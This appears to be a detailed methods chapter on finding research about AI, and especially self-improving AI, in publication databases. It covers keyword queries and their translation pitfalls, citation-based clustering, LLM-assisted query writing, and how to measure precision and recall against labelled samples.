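Nobody can think of every term for a field as large as AI. Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021) took most of their search terms for *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* from papers that were clearly about AI.

They began with what they called benchmark records. A search for "artificial intelligence" in part of Web of Science returned 24,807 records, many of them about applying AI in some industry. They kept the 9,422 in eight computing categories, read the titles and abstracts, and deleted another 818, which left 8,604. They added 32,640 records from 19 leading AI journals, because many AI papers never use the phrase "artificial intelligence". From the keywords attached to all these records, they removed rare terms and vague ones such as "system" and "design", which left 214 candidate terms.

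Ten of these became the core query. They were "artificial intelligence" and nine terms that often appeared with it, such as "machine learning", "neural net*" and "expert system$" (the dollar sign stands for one letter or none). For each of the other 204 candidate terms, Liu and colleagues calculated a hit ratio, the share of the records found by that term that the core query also found. They accepted terms with a ratio of 70% or more and rejected those with 30% or less. For each term in between, they read 25 randomly chosen abstracts that the term had found and the core query had not, and accepted the term if more than half were about AI.

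| Candidate | Records | Also found by the core query | Hit ratio | Relevant in sample of 25 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 5,836 | 5,042 | 86.4% | No sample needed | Accept |
| Multiple kernel learning | 694 | 259 | 37.3% | 25 | Accept |
| Adaptive learning | 1,514 | 602 | 39.8% | 12 | Reject |
| Chatbot | 153 | 67 | 43.8% | 8 | Reject |
| AI | 17,949 | 3,119 | 17.4% | No sample needed | Reject |

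A query about AI may leave out the term "AI" because the abbreviation also stands for artificial insemination, avian influenza, aridity index and many other things. More than 10,500 publications in Web of Science used it alongside "artificial insemination".

Of the 84 candidates in the middle band, 61 passed. Together with the 10 core terms and the 28 with high hit ratios, they brought the final query to 99 terms. The query also included everything in the journals that Web of Science classes as AI.

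The procedure's great advantage is that it is clear enough for others to repeat, but its samples are small. "Adaptive learning" had 12 relevant abstracts out of 25, one short of passing, and the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The more serious problem for early warning is that the hit ratio favours terms that appear alongside established ones. If the first papers on a new method don't mention neural networks or machine learning, the method's name will score badly and may never reach the sampling stage. That is acceptable for describing a field as it stands, but an analyst looking for something new should also read a sample from the low-scoring terms.

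### One collection, many definitions of AI

Liu and colleagues then ran their query and three others on the same set of Web of Science articles, published from January 2010 to May 2020.

| Definition of AI | Articles |
|---|---|
| The phrase "artificial intelligence" alone | 13,310 |
| A longer keyword list by Zhou and colleagues | 57,993 |
| Liu and colleagues | 337,174 |
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | 532,314 |

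The largest count is 40 times the smallest. Much of the difference between the top two comes from "logistic regression", "hidden Markov model" and "fuzzy logic", which WIPO included and Liu and colleagues did not. These three terms matched 195,477 articles. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method in medicine, and when Liu and colleagues checked the medical and public health papers by hand, very few were related to AI.

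A few broad terms can dominate a long list. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) describes a Scopus search using 203 terms, which were left after overly generic ones were removed from a list of 364. The search found 5,193,154 papers since 2000, about half of them from the five most frequent terms. One of these, "image processing", had been marked as somewhat general by expert reviewers of an earlier OECD list. Checking the five most frequent terms is therefore more useful than debating the other 198.

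In *Definition of the research and innovation field "Artificial Intelligence"*, Beckert and Kroll (2024) of Fraunhofer ISI, a German institute for innovation research, compared eight studies of how to find AI research. They found that even studies with similar methods produced very different keyword lists. They also reported a test in which CSET ran four methods on a single collection of 72 million publications. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) gives the exact counts.

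| Method | AI publications found | With a Chinese institution |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword query (104 English and 35 Chinese terms) | 2,489,773 | 44% |
| Topic scores that software gives each paper | 2,719,355 | 41% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv's subject labels | 2,711,210 | 38% |
| Clusters of papers linked by citations | 1,733,379 | 35% |

The methods differ more than the three similar totals suggest. About 5 million publications were counted as AI by at least one method, but only about 595,000 by all four. Of the publications the keyword query found, 28% were found by no other method. Some of these are presumably papers that only keywords can find and others are mistakes, but the counts alone do not separate the two. When Schoeberl and colleagues tested the methods on papers with known labels, the keyword query did worse than the classifier.

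The choice of method also affects what the analyst concludes. China's share of AI research is nine percentage points higher when measured with keywords than with citation clusters. An analyst who switched methods between two reports could mistake that difference for a sharp rise or fall in China's share.

### Searching in Chinese

Translation adds more mistakes, and a researcher who does not read the language will not notice them. Hannas and colleagues at CSET, who watched for general AI in China, published their bilingual keyword list in 2022. They called it a first attempt and were still looking for the right balance between too wide and too narrow. Most entries are sensible, but these are some of the hard cases.

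| English entry | Chinese entry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| relative strength index (RSI) | 相对强度指数 | A stock-market indicator, unrelated to self-improving AI |
| architecture search | 建筑搜索 | 建筑 means architecture in the sense of buildings |
| intelligence explosion | 知识爆炸 | Means "knowledge explosion" |
| embodiment | 体现 | An everyday word for showing or reflecting something |
| awareness | 意识 | A common word, which the list also gives for "consciousness" |
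| parameter | 参数 | Appears in papers from almost every quantitative field |
| singularity | 奇点 | Also a term in mathematics and in the physics of black holes |

RSI is a common abbreviation for recursive self-improvement, and presumably somebody wrongly expanded it as "relative strength index". The correct phrase is also on the list, so the mistake would not have made the team miss papers, but it could have returned many papers about share prices. Requiring an AI term as well would not have removed them all, because people who train neural networks to predict share prices often use the relative strength index as an input.

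The mistake with "architecture search" is worse because it loses relevant papers. In AI, the phrase refers to software that searches for better neural network designs, one of the more obvious topics to watch for signs of AI improving AI. Chinese researchers usually write 架构 or 结构 for this sense of "architecture". A query that used the word for the architecture of buildings would miss their papers and return very little else, and an analyst might conclude that nobody in China was working on the subject.

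Broad words such as "parameter", "awareness" and "singularity" are correct translations but useless on their own. Requiring "artificial intelligence" to appear nearby makes "singularity" useful, but probably not "parameter", because AI papers mention parameters so often.

One way to avoid such mistakes is to build the query separately in each language instead of translating it. For the keyword query in the four-method test, Schoeberl and colleagues started with a few seed terms in English and in Chinese, searched, looked for other terms in the relevant papers, and repeated the process for each language. This gave them the words that Chinese authors actually use. Even so, their 35 Chinese terms and 104 English terms may not cover the two literatures equally well. *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research* (2025) tested keyword and citation methods on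 research joining neuroscience and computer science, and found all of them biased against authors who do not speak English.

### From 500 papers to 850

Keywords were only the start of the search in *China's Cognitive AI Research*, the 2023 study in which CSET looked for Chinese papers on topics that might lead to general AI. The team followed eight steps:

1. Write English and Chinese search terms that cover the subject.
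2. Run them on the web and in collections of journals.
3. Have experts choose among the papers.
4. Use details of the chosen papers, such as authors, laboratories and funding codes, to search again.
5. Merge the results and work out which names refer to the same person or institution.
6. Have experts assess what the papers say and how good they are.
7. Identify the main people and institutions.
8. Judge the state of the field and where it is going.

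For the search terms, the team listed abilities that machine learning still lacked and that brain research might help with. They sorted these into a dozen categories, including memory, perception, embodiment, awareness and "sensemaking", which covered reasoning and common sense. This time they checked that people really use each translated term.

The first searches returned about 500 documents from 2018 to 2022. The team removed papers that were purely about neuroscience and set aside many on brain-computer interfaces for another study. They then wanted to look up the authors of the best papers, to find work that the keywords had missed. There was no time to look up everybody, so they used a point score to choose:

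| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The study's expert considers the paper significant | 2 |
| The journal ranks in the top half | 1 |
| A national funding body or ministry paid for the work | 1 |
| Citations are in the top half, adjusted for year | 1 |
| Downloads are in the top half, adjusted for year | 1 |

A paper qualified if it scored three points or more, and about a third did. A paper the expert liked needed one more point, while any other paper needed three of the remaining four. A paper with only the expert's approval failed, so an important result from an unfunded group, in a minor journal that few people had read yet, would not have led to a search for its authors' other work. That is a flaw in a method meant for early warning, but the damage was limited because the score only decided whose names to search, and the paper itself could stay in the collection.

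Searching the authors' names added about 130 papers and brought the total to 506. The team then searched for leading scientists they already knew and for the subject and funding codes of chosen papers. They also went through the websites of AI institutes and every issue of the Chinese journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Papers that Chinese scientists had published in English were unexpectedly the hardest to handle, because English spelling loses most of the information in a Chinese name. The team could not match 30% of these papers' first authors to their names in Chinese characters.

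After several rounds of removing irrelevant papers, the team had 850. Fewer than half seem to have come from the original keyword searches, since only about 376 papers were left before the team began searching for authors. In the team's experience, the first search terms usually miss relevant work, and searching again with details from the papers found can double the number.

They also excluded thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars, drones, "safe cities" and teaching. They skipped a great deal of research on recognising faces, emotions and gait, where they thought the technology was old and the motive more political than scientific. These exclusions required judgement. Other people can inspect the 850 papers that resulted, but CSET admits that its choice of papers rested on expert opinion that "cannot be reproduced externally".

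How much this matters depends on what the count is used for. CSET wanted to know whether Chinese scientists who said they were working towards general AI were actually doing the research, and 850 papers across all the categories are good evidence that many were. But that count should not be the baseline for a warning. If another team repeated the study and found 1,200 papers, nobody could tell how much of the increase came from more research in China and how much from experts applying looser criteria.

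### When researchers change their words

*New features*, a post from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), describes keyword searches as "brittle" because an analyst may miss an important word, or researchers may start to use different ones. For example, when Beckert and Kroll compared keyword lists for AI, they found neither "large language model" nor "transformer" (the neural-network design behind most such models) in the OECD's list of 168 terms from 2020, the query by Liu and colleagues, or CSET's list, which was still in use in 2023. Yet in the first nine months of 2023, 36 of the 40 most-cited AI papers on arXiv were about large language models.

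The old lists still caught some of this work, because many papers on language models also mention machine learning or natural language processing, which were on the lists. But once everybody in a field knows that language models are a kind of machine learning, authors have less reason to say so in an abstract. Adding the new terms can bring in irrelevant results, because "transformer" is also the name of a piece of electrical equipment.

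A sensible decision to reject a search term can quickly go out of date. When Liu and colleagues checked "chatbot" in early 2020, only 8 of 25 sampled papers were relevant, so they were right to reject it under their rule, but ChatGPT appeared less than three years later.

Beckert and Kroll wrote a new list with 19 main entries and 72 sub-entries, including "generative AI", "foundation models" and "large language models". After trial runs, they added a condition to terms that returned too many irrelevant papers, as in "protein AND artificial intelligence", and removed terms that returned very few. Removing rare terms is sensible for measuring a whole field, but early warning requires keeping them, since there will be very few papers about a new danger at first. There is no term for recursive self-improvement in their September 2024 list, in the query by Liu and colleagues, or in the list of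 104 English and 35 Chinese terms that CSET used in its four-method test. CSET's separate 2022 list for watching China does have one.

A keyword list can also become outdated because of the theory behind it. CSET's 2023 study assumed that the way to general AI was to model human thinking, so it based its categories largely on what human minds can do. It included large language models in a category called "generative" but did not focus on them. CSET acknowledged that this path might not be the quickest or most likely one. By late 2024, Beckert and Kroll considered generative AI and large language models the most advanced areas of AI research. A laboratory approaching general AI just by training bigger language models could have had fewer papers in CSET's collection than one studying artificial emotions.

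A regular search for new vocabulary can help. In one of the studies that Beckert and Kroll compared, Gao and Ding (2022) looked for terms that were suddenly becoming more frequent, especially in conference papers, which come out faster than journal articles. But a term has to appear in a fair number of papers before its growth stands out, so this method will find a new word some time after its first use.

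### Asking a language model for the terms

Language models can write queries with many synonyms in seconds, but in one test their queries missed more relevant studies than experts' queries did. Wang and colleagues gave ten models the topics of published medical reviews and compared the resulting queries with the experts' originals. The experts' queries had a recall of 84% and a precision of 2%. The best recall from a model was 65%, from OpenAI's o1, with a precision of 11%. Most other combinations of model and instructions had a recall below 50%.

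Giving the model some known relevant papers helped. On another set of reviews, a version of GPT-3.5 reached 64% recall this way, against 72% for the experts, although its precision was below 1%. Some of the models' queries had unclosed brackets or other faults. Wang and colleagues rejected these automatically and asked the model again, up to 20 times. An earlier study by other researchers skipped this check, and its best average recall on the first set of reviews was only 15%.

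The survey *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) summarises research that found language models most promising for writing queries when time is short and precision matters more than recall. An analyst who is afraid of missing one crucial paper needs recall more than precision.

However, these models were fairly old and wrote their queries without seeing any results. Clarke and Smucker (2026), in *Boolean queries are all you need?*, let GPT-5.5 work more like a person. It wrote a query, read an extract from the top result, and then either revised the query or read on, for up to 100 rounds per topic. Asked which social issues goth rock addressed, it tried words such as "alienation", "despair" and "post-punk", none of which were in the question. Across 86 topics, it did better than many standard search systems, but worse than many systems that use a language model to re-sort their results.

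The main score in that test depends on the ten top-ranked documents, so it does not show how many relevant documents the model missed. The test collection was also public when the model was trained. The model often combined unusual phrases such as "make this issue known", while people who write queries for this search engine tend to use common ones such as "united states". A model that can guess unusual wording could help find the paper whose author never writes "self-improvement".

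Kawano and colleagues found a different weakness in the patent searches. Recall here measures what share of the patents cited in the experts' reports the queries found. "Typical set" is the median, across the patents found, of the size of the smallest set of results containing each patent. It indicates how much someone would have to read.

| Who wrote the queries | Recall | Typical set |
|---|---|---|
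| Experts | 97% | 282 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with instructions only | 97% | 995 |
| The same model, trained to narrow its searches line by line | 88% | 49 |
| The same model, trained on scores for whole searches | 99% | 130 |

Without special training, the model found as many of the patents as the experts did, but its result sets were more than three times as large. With training on scores for whole searches, it did better than the experts on both measures. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who were also looking for relevant patents that they did not end up citing.

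Kawano and colleagues trained their model on thousands of past searches with known answers. Nobody has a similar archive for early warnings about AI, because there have been few confirmed cases and each had its own vocabulary. An analyst could train a model on ordinary AI topics and hope that it also works for early warnings, but Kawano and colleagues tested theirs almost entirely on technical areas that were also in its training data.

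Language models are already useful for the more mechanical parts of building a query. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026) describes using GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite published queries for a different database. People checked a random quarter of the rewritten queries and found that only seven needed corrections, all minor. To find new terms, an analyst could give a model each month's relevant papers, ask for words that the query lacks, and check each suggestion by reading 25 of the extra records it brings in. The model should work from these papers rather than from its training data alone, which lacks any terms coined after training ended.

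## Searching by citation

A reference list can connect a paper to related work that uses different words. Eugene Garfield, who later founded the first large citation index for science, gave an example in 1955 that Klavans and Boyack (2015) retell in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*. In 1946 Hans Selye published a paper on "general adaptation syndrome", the body's response to prolonged stress. Over the next five years, 23 articles in the same journal cited it, but indexers filed them under different subject codes, and for the first few years the index had no heading for the syndrome. A search for everything that cited Selye's paper would have found all 23 articles, including some that a subject search would have missed.

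### Finding a paper that the queries missed

All three keyword queries for self-improving AI missed a paper whose abstract read "Each generation of the system designs the training run for the next." In the invented network below, this paper is D. The analyst has already found C because its authors call their system a self-improving agent.

| Paper | Year | Subject | Papers it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
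| A | 2019 | Software that searches for better programs | None of the others |
| B | 2020 | Training a model on its own best answers | None of the others |
| C | 2022 | A self-improving agent that builds new tools | A, B |
| D | 2023 | Each generation designs the next one's training run | A, B |
| E | 2024 | A comparison of the systems in C and D | C, D |
| F | 2025 | A larger version of the system in D | D, E |

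In a backward citation search, the analyst reads the reference list of a known paper, and in a forward search they look up later papers that cite it. Starting from paper C, a backward search finds papers A and B, which C cites, and a forward search finds paper E, which cites C. A second search, either forward from A or backward from E, finds paper D, which cites A and is cited by E. Researchers call this repeated searching snowballing.

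The average article in Scopus from 2010 had about 35 references, so following references back two steps from one paper can return more than 1,200 records. Many will be irrelevant, because authors cite papers for many reasons. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) suspect that many people cite Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* only to mention a well-known paradox about which tasks are difficult for machines.

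There are three ways to define a link between two papers:

| Type of link | Meaning | Pairs in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | One paper cites the other | A–C, B–C, A–D, B–D, C–E, D–E, D–F, E–F |
| Bibliographic coupling | Both papers cite the same earlier paper | C–D (through A and B), E–F (through D) |
| Co-citation | A later paper cites both | A–B (by C and D), C–D (by E), D–E (by F) |

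C and D do not cite each other, but they are linked in both indirect ways. They are bibliographically coupled from the day D appears, and this link never changes because reference lists are fixed. Their co-citation link begins only when E cites them both a year later, and it can grow, as *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) points out. F, the newest paper, has no co-citation links because nobody has cited it yet.

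### How software builds clusters

Snowballing by hand soon becomes impractical, so researchers use software to sort a whole collection into citation clusters, groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite the rest of the literature. Most now use direct citations, partly because there are fewer of them to process than co-citation or bibliographic coupling links. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2018) reports about 600 million direct citations, roughly 30 billion co-citation links and 100 billion bibliographic coupling links in one large database.

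*Academic information retrieval using citation clusters* (Bascur, Verberne and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard method for grouping papers by their citations. It scores each possible grouping as L − rP, where L is the number of direct citations between papers in the same cluster, P is the number of pairs of papers in the same cluster, and r is the penalty per pair, which the researcher chooses. The Leiden algorithm then looks for the grouping with the highest score.

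| Grouping of the six papers | L | P | Score if r = 0.3 | Score if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster of six | 8 | 15 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| A, B, C and D, E, F | 5 | 6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

If r is 0.3, the best grouping is a single cluster, and an analyst who looks up C's cluster will find D. If r is 0.4, the best grouping puts C and D in different clusters, and the analyst will find only A and B. Neither value is wrong, and Bascur and colleagues found no established rule for choosing one. In a real collection, almost all pairs of papers have no citation between them, so r has to be much smaller. Bascur and colleagues started with an r of 0.00002 and tripled it at each level as they divided clusters into smaller ones.

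### From known papers to people

Probasco and Schoeberl at CSET started with papers by authors affiliated with the US Department of Defense and found them in 34,387 of the 85,643 clusters in CSET's Map of Science, an online tool that displays clusters of papers. They kept a cluster only if at least one of the department's papers was prominent in it, papers in other clusters cited its work unusually often, and at least half of its papers were about AI. That left 17 clusters, which they gave to six experts.

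Picking the clusters with the largest share of department papers would have turned up mostly familiar military topics, such as detecting targets in infrared images. The experts were more interested in a fast-growing cluster on detecting forged images, which was largely new to them.

The Map's page for each cluster lists its key articles from the past five years, its most prolific authors and the organisations they work for. ETO's *Documentation* for the Map states that users cannot search it for an individual paper or person, so an analyst with a few known papers would have to look them up in the underlying cluster data. The analyst could then read the key articles to check that the cluster is relevant, and list its authors and institutions. Anyone prominent on that list who did not appear in the keyword results may be doing the same work but describing it in different terms.

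An analyst can also use keywords to find the clusters. In CSET's *Who cares about trust*, Toney and Probasco picked out 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used terms connected with trustworthy AI. Those clusters also contained relevant papers that used none of the terms.

Toner and Acharya set a lower threshold in their search for AI safety research. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the sample was relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

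### Clusters compared with keyword queries

CSET has used both methods for years. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) consider keyword queries practical, but slow to write and maintain and likely to go stale. They value clusters for finding relevant papers that do not use the expected terms, but warn that clusters do not neatly match particular topics and vary in how well they work as a search tool.

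Bascur and colleagues tested clusters of papers on 25 published medical reviews. For each review, software started with a network of about seven million papers and repeatedly chose the most promising smaller cluster. The software was given the relevant papers in advance, so a real user would do worse. Even so, the results ranged from good to poor, and nothing about a review's topic seemed to predict how well the search would work.

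One of the failures was a review of retinoic acid as a treatment for a childhood cancer. The relevant papers shared a topic, but the software had formed a cluster around a different drug for the same disease, which probably scattered the retinoic acid papers among other clusters. Papers on self-improving AI could easily be scattered in a similar way, among clusters on robotics, programming tools or language models, depending on what each group of researchers usually cites.

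When the clusters and the keyword queries returned about the same number of papers, only around 10% were the same. In a review of arthritis drugs, the cluster contained a relevant paper that the query had missed because the medical index filed one drug under an unexpected heading. The study is good evidence for using both methods, but it cannot show which finds more relevant papers overall, because it counted a paper as relevant only if the query had found it.

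### Which links reveal a new field first

In *Comparative study on methods of detecting research fronts* (2009), Shibata, Kajikawa and colleagues compared the three types of link in research on gallium nitride (a semiconductor), complex networks and carbon nanotubes. They built a network of each type for each field, divided it into clusters, and measured the clusters' size, the average age of their papers, and how densely the papers were connected. Co-citation did worst and direct citation did best, because direct citation could detect large, young clusters earlier.

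The poor result for co-citation makes sense, since two papers have no co-citation link until a third cites both. The case for direct citation over bibliographic coupling is less clear. In a 2010 study, Klavans and Boyack compared all three methods on more than two million documents from a five-year period. They judged accuracy by whether papers funded by the same grant were grouped together. Bibliographic coupling came first, co-citation second and direct citation a distant third. Direct citation came first in their 2015 study, but that study used 17 years of papers for direct citation and only one year for bibliographic coupling.

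Direct citation therefore seems to need a long period to work well, because many related papers published within a few years of each other have no chance to cite one another. The studies also measured different things, and a large, young cluster isn't necessarily accurate. The three fields Shibata and colleagues studied did not include AI. AI researchers often cite preprints that are only weeks old, so direct citation might work better there. For papers from the past few months, an analyst should probably use bibliographic coupling as well. Software can also combine all three kinds of link. *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications* (2019) describes a formula that does this and can give direct citations extra weight.

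### New papers and missing references

New papers have few citations, which is the most obvious objection to citation methods. Of the articles and reviews published in 2010, 28% still had none by the end of 2012. This matters less for a forward search, which depends on the new paper's own references. An alert for anything that cites D will pick up F as soon as the database has processed F's reference list.

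It matters much more for clusters. According to the *Documentation* for ETO's cluster dataset, the software forms clusters only from articles at least 1,000 days old, then adds each newer article to the cluster it has the strongest connection with. ETO last rebuilt the clusters in December 2025, so papers published after about March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, were not used to form them. All but 20 of the 173 papers in the arXiv search for recursive self-improvement date from 2026, so they would have to join clusters formed from older work. The software also breaks up any cluster with fewer than 50 papers, and a new danger might have that few at first. Forecasting which existing clusters will grow does not solve this problem.

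The experts who reviewed the 17 military clusters expected to see large language models but found none. Probasco and Schoeberl attribute this partly to their own selection rules and partly to the time it takes for a discovery to lead to its first papers and for those papers to grow into a cluster.

Citation searches also depend on the database having the references. arXiv's own records do not list them, so another service has to extract them from the text of each paper. Citation searches also cannot find papers that are not in the collection, and the Map has no papers that are available only in China-based journals. Toner and Acharya found no extra clusters when they searched with Chinese translations of their keywords, which suggests that Chinese safety researchers either published in English or cited enough English-language work to join the same clusters. But CSET's corpus still included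 the main Chinese journal database at the time.

Company reports can also be hard to find by citation, because a company can publish one without a reviewer who insists on proper references. If D is a company report that cites nothing, it has no links to A and B, and so no bibliographic coupling with C. The analyst can still find D through E, which cites both C and D, but only a year later. If nobody outside the company writes about the system, the analyst has no citation to follow.

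### Clusters and categories of risk

A cluster reflects who cites whom, so it rarely matches a risk that an analyst wants to watch. Toner and Acharya found that about 96% of papers were relevant in the largest cluster on robustness, which concerns AI systems that fail under attack or in unusual conditions. The largest cluster on reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from people, was only about 68% relevant, and most of it concerned robots that learn by watching demonstrations.

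The cluster closest to loss of control had 1,268 papers, of which about 41% were relevant to AI safety. It included technical safety work, but also the philosophy of intelligence, surveys of public opinion and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. If that cluster doubled, an analyst would have to read the new papers to find out whether anything dangerous had happened.

Clusters also change whenever CSET rebuilds them. CSET did this after Toner and Acharya finished their analysis but before it was published, so their eight clusters no longer existed in the same form. Anyone who wants to follow a topic over several years should therefore save the list of papers as well as the cluster's number.

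### Adding the text

Comparing the text of papers can make up for some missing citations. *Detecting Research Fronts Using Weighted Citation Networks* (Fujita, Kajikawa and colleagues, 2012) weighted citation links by the papers' publication years and keyword similarity. ETO has combined citations with text since December 2025. A language model turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and the software adds these similarities to the citation network. A new paper with no citations can then join a cluster based on its abstract. The model handles many languages, so it could also place a Chinese paper whose references are missing. ETO's documentation includes no test of whether the new clusters are better for searching, and the rules about new papers and small clusters still apply.

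Aiken and colleagues instead used software to judge each paper separately. For cybersecurity, they trained a model on arXiv's subject labels. For language models and computer chips, they used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarise each title and abstract in one sentence and then classify the paper from that summary.

| Topic | Papers found since 2010 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 507,828 | 80% | 75% |
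| Development of large language models | 58,764 | 88% | 100% |
| Chip design and fabrication | 1,198,381 | 86% | 73% |

These are good results for topics that do not fit traditional subject categories, although the method covered only papers in English. The method does not need citations or a fixed list of words, but someone still has to describe the topic. An analyst could describe self-improving AI by what such a system does, then have a language model check each paper found by a citation search against that description.

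## Testing a search against labelled samples

Keyword queries, citation searches and language models can each produce a list of papers, but they don't measure how good the list is. To measure this, an analyst needs to compare the results with a labelled sample, which is a set of records that people have read and marked relevant or irrelevant.

### How people label records

The first step is to write down what counts as relevant. ETO did this for AI safety research, a field with no agreed boundaries. It defined the field as research focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real conditions, with as few harmful side effects as possible. Most of ETO's written guidance consists of rules for difficult cases. Work on robustness, bias or explaining an AI system's decisions usually counts, while research agendas and polls of researchers usually do not. A short impact assessment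 does not make an otherwise unrelated article relevant. Labellers should leave out any article whose relevance is unclear.

CSET staff tried the definition on real articles and revised it several times. ETO staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75% of the time.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

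κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two labellers each mark 30% of articles as relevant. By chance alone, they would both say "relevant" for 9% of articles and "irrelevant" for 49%, so they would agree on 58%. Agreement of 75% would give a kappa of 0.40, which is not very good. If each marked only 10% as relevant, chance agreement would be 82%, so 75% would be worse than chance. For a rare subject like self-improving AI, labellers can therefore agree on a high percentage of articles and still do little better than chance.

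Low agreement between coders often means that the criteria are vague, but it can also mean that the question is hard. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, studied which scientific papers use AI as a research method. They gave five coders half an hour of training and had three of them read each of 911 abstracts. The coders agreed about 75% of the time on whether the methods were AI. Some abstracts only implied their methods, and some methods were borderline, such as "artificial bee colony", a search technique that adapts as it runs but does not learn from data.

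The labellers then have to settle their disagreements, either by discussion or by asking another person to decide. They should keep their original labels, because agreement measured after a discussion is not informative. Labellers who know what the software chose may also defer to it. For *BioMedJImpact* (2026), a dataset on AI in biomedical journals, three people judged whether articles involved AI without knowing a language model's answers, and their kappa was above 0.8. The coders for Castro-Torres and colleagues first settled disagreements among themselves, then compared their labels with a language model's and agreed on a final version. The model's precision was 83.0% against the first set of labels and 85.8% against the final one. Some of that increase probably came from correcting real mistakes, but deference to the model may also have contributed.

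Finally, the analyst should set aside some labelled records while building the search. If they add terms until the query finds every relevant record in the sample, its recall on that sample will be 100%, even if it misses many relevant records elsewhere. ETO combined its labelled articles with 15,000 unlabelled ones and put 70% in a training set, 15% in a development set and 15% in a validation set. Its staff used the development set to write 83 simple rules, mostly keyword matches, and trained a model on the labels these rules produced. On the validation set, the model had a precision of 73% and a recall of 80%. People disagreed about one article in four, so some of the model's apparent mistakes must be articles that another labeller would have marked differently.

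### Papers that warn and papers that build

For self-improving AI, the hardest decision is what to do with papers whose authors discuss such a system but have not built one. Asking two questions about each record helps. These abstracts are invented.

| Abstract | Is it about self-improving AI? | Did the authors run such a system? |
|---|---|---|
| "We argue that self-improving AI could escape human control." | Yes | No |
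| "We prove a limit on how far a program can improve itself." | Yes | No |
| "Our agent edited its own code for 80 rounds and solved more tasks each time." | Yes | Yes |
| "The model checks its answer and corrects it before replying." | Criteria must decide | Criteria must decide |

If the labellers mark both the first and third abstracts as "relevant", nobody can later tell whether a rising count reflects more concern about a risk or more work on developing the technology. In the arXiv search by Chen and colleagues, this labelling choice alone changed precision from 98% to 66%.

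The same problem affects searches for AI in general. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares two classifiers (programs that sort records into categories) that disagreed mainly because one also counted papers that study AI without using it. That broader definition suited the study, which was about scientists' attitudes to AI. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* separates research on AI, which develops new methods, from research with AI, which applies existing methods to another science. An analyst watching for dangerous capabilities would usually care more about research on AI, but might search for research with AI to find out, for example, whether biologists are using AI to design viruses.

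### Precision, recall and F1

Comparing a search with the labels sorts the records into four groups. True positives (TP) are relevant records that the search returned, and false positives (FP) are irrelevant records that it returned. False negatives (FN) are relevant records that it missed. True negatives are irrelevant records that it left out, and they don't appear in these formulas:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

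Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, and is low when either is low. In the earlier collection of 10,000 records, of which 40 were relevant, a query that returned everything would have 100% recall and 0.4% precision. The ordinary average of the two is about 50%, but F1 is 0.8%. The actual query, with 20% precision and 50% recall, had an F1 of 29%.

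F1 weights precision and recall equally, although recall usually matters more for early warning. A search with 90% precision and 45% recall has the same F1, 60%, as a search with 45% precision and 90% recall, but it misses 55% of the relevant documents instead of 10%.

These scores come from samples, so they are uncertain. Suppose a query returns 2,000 records, the analyst reads 400 chosen at random, and 60 are relevant. The estimated precision is 60/400, or 15%. The usual rough formula for a 95% confidence interval is

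p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share found and n is the number read. This gives 15% ± 3.5 percentage points. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small shares, gives about 12% to 19%. If analysts drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true precision. The 2,000 results therefore include roughly 300 relevant records, and probably between 240 and 380. To halve the width of the interval, the analyst would have to read about four times as many.

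### Why recall is harder to measure

To measure recall, the analyst also has to know how many relevant records the query missed. Suppose the database has a million records that the query did not return. The analyst reads a random sample of 3,000 and finds nothing relevant.

The query may have missed relevant papers even though a random sample of the records it did not return contained none. If a share r of the unreturned records is relevant, the probability of finding none in n random records is about (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an r of about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. With 3,000 records read, r could be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 missed papers in a million unreturned records. The query found about 300 relevant papers, so its recall could be anywhere from 23% (300/1,300) to 100%.

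Using a lower confidence level does not help much. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes software for estimating counts in large databases, uses 90%, where the limit is about 2.3/n. In its example of 50,000 patients, there could still be up to 115 matches when the sample contains none, so it suggests that the software display "fewer than 115" instead of zero.

Labelling mistakes also matter more here, because each of the 3,000 records represents about 333 unreturned records. If a labeller wrongly marks one as relevant, the estimate of missed papers rises from 0 to 333 and estimated recall falls from 100% to 47%. It is therefore worth having a second person check any record marked relevant in the unreturned sample. Wrongly marking a relevant record as irrelevant raises estimated recall, and is harder to catch.

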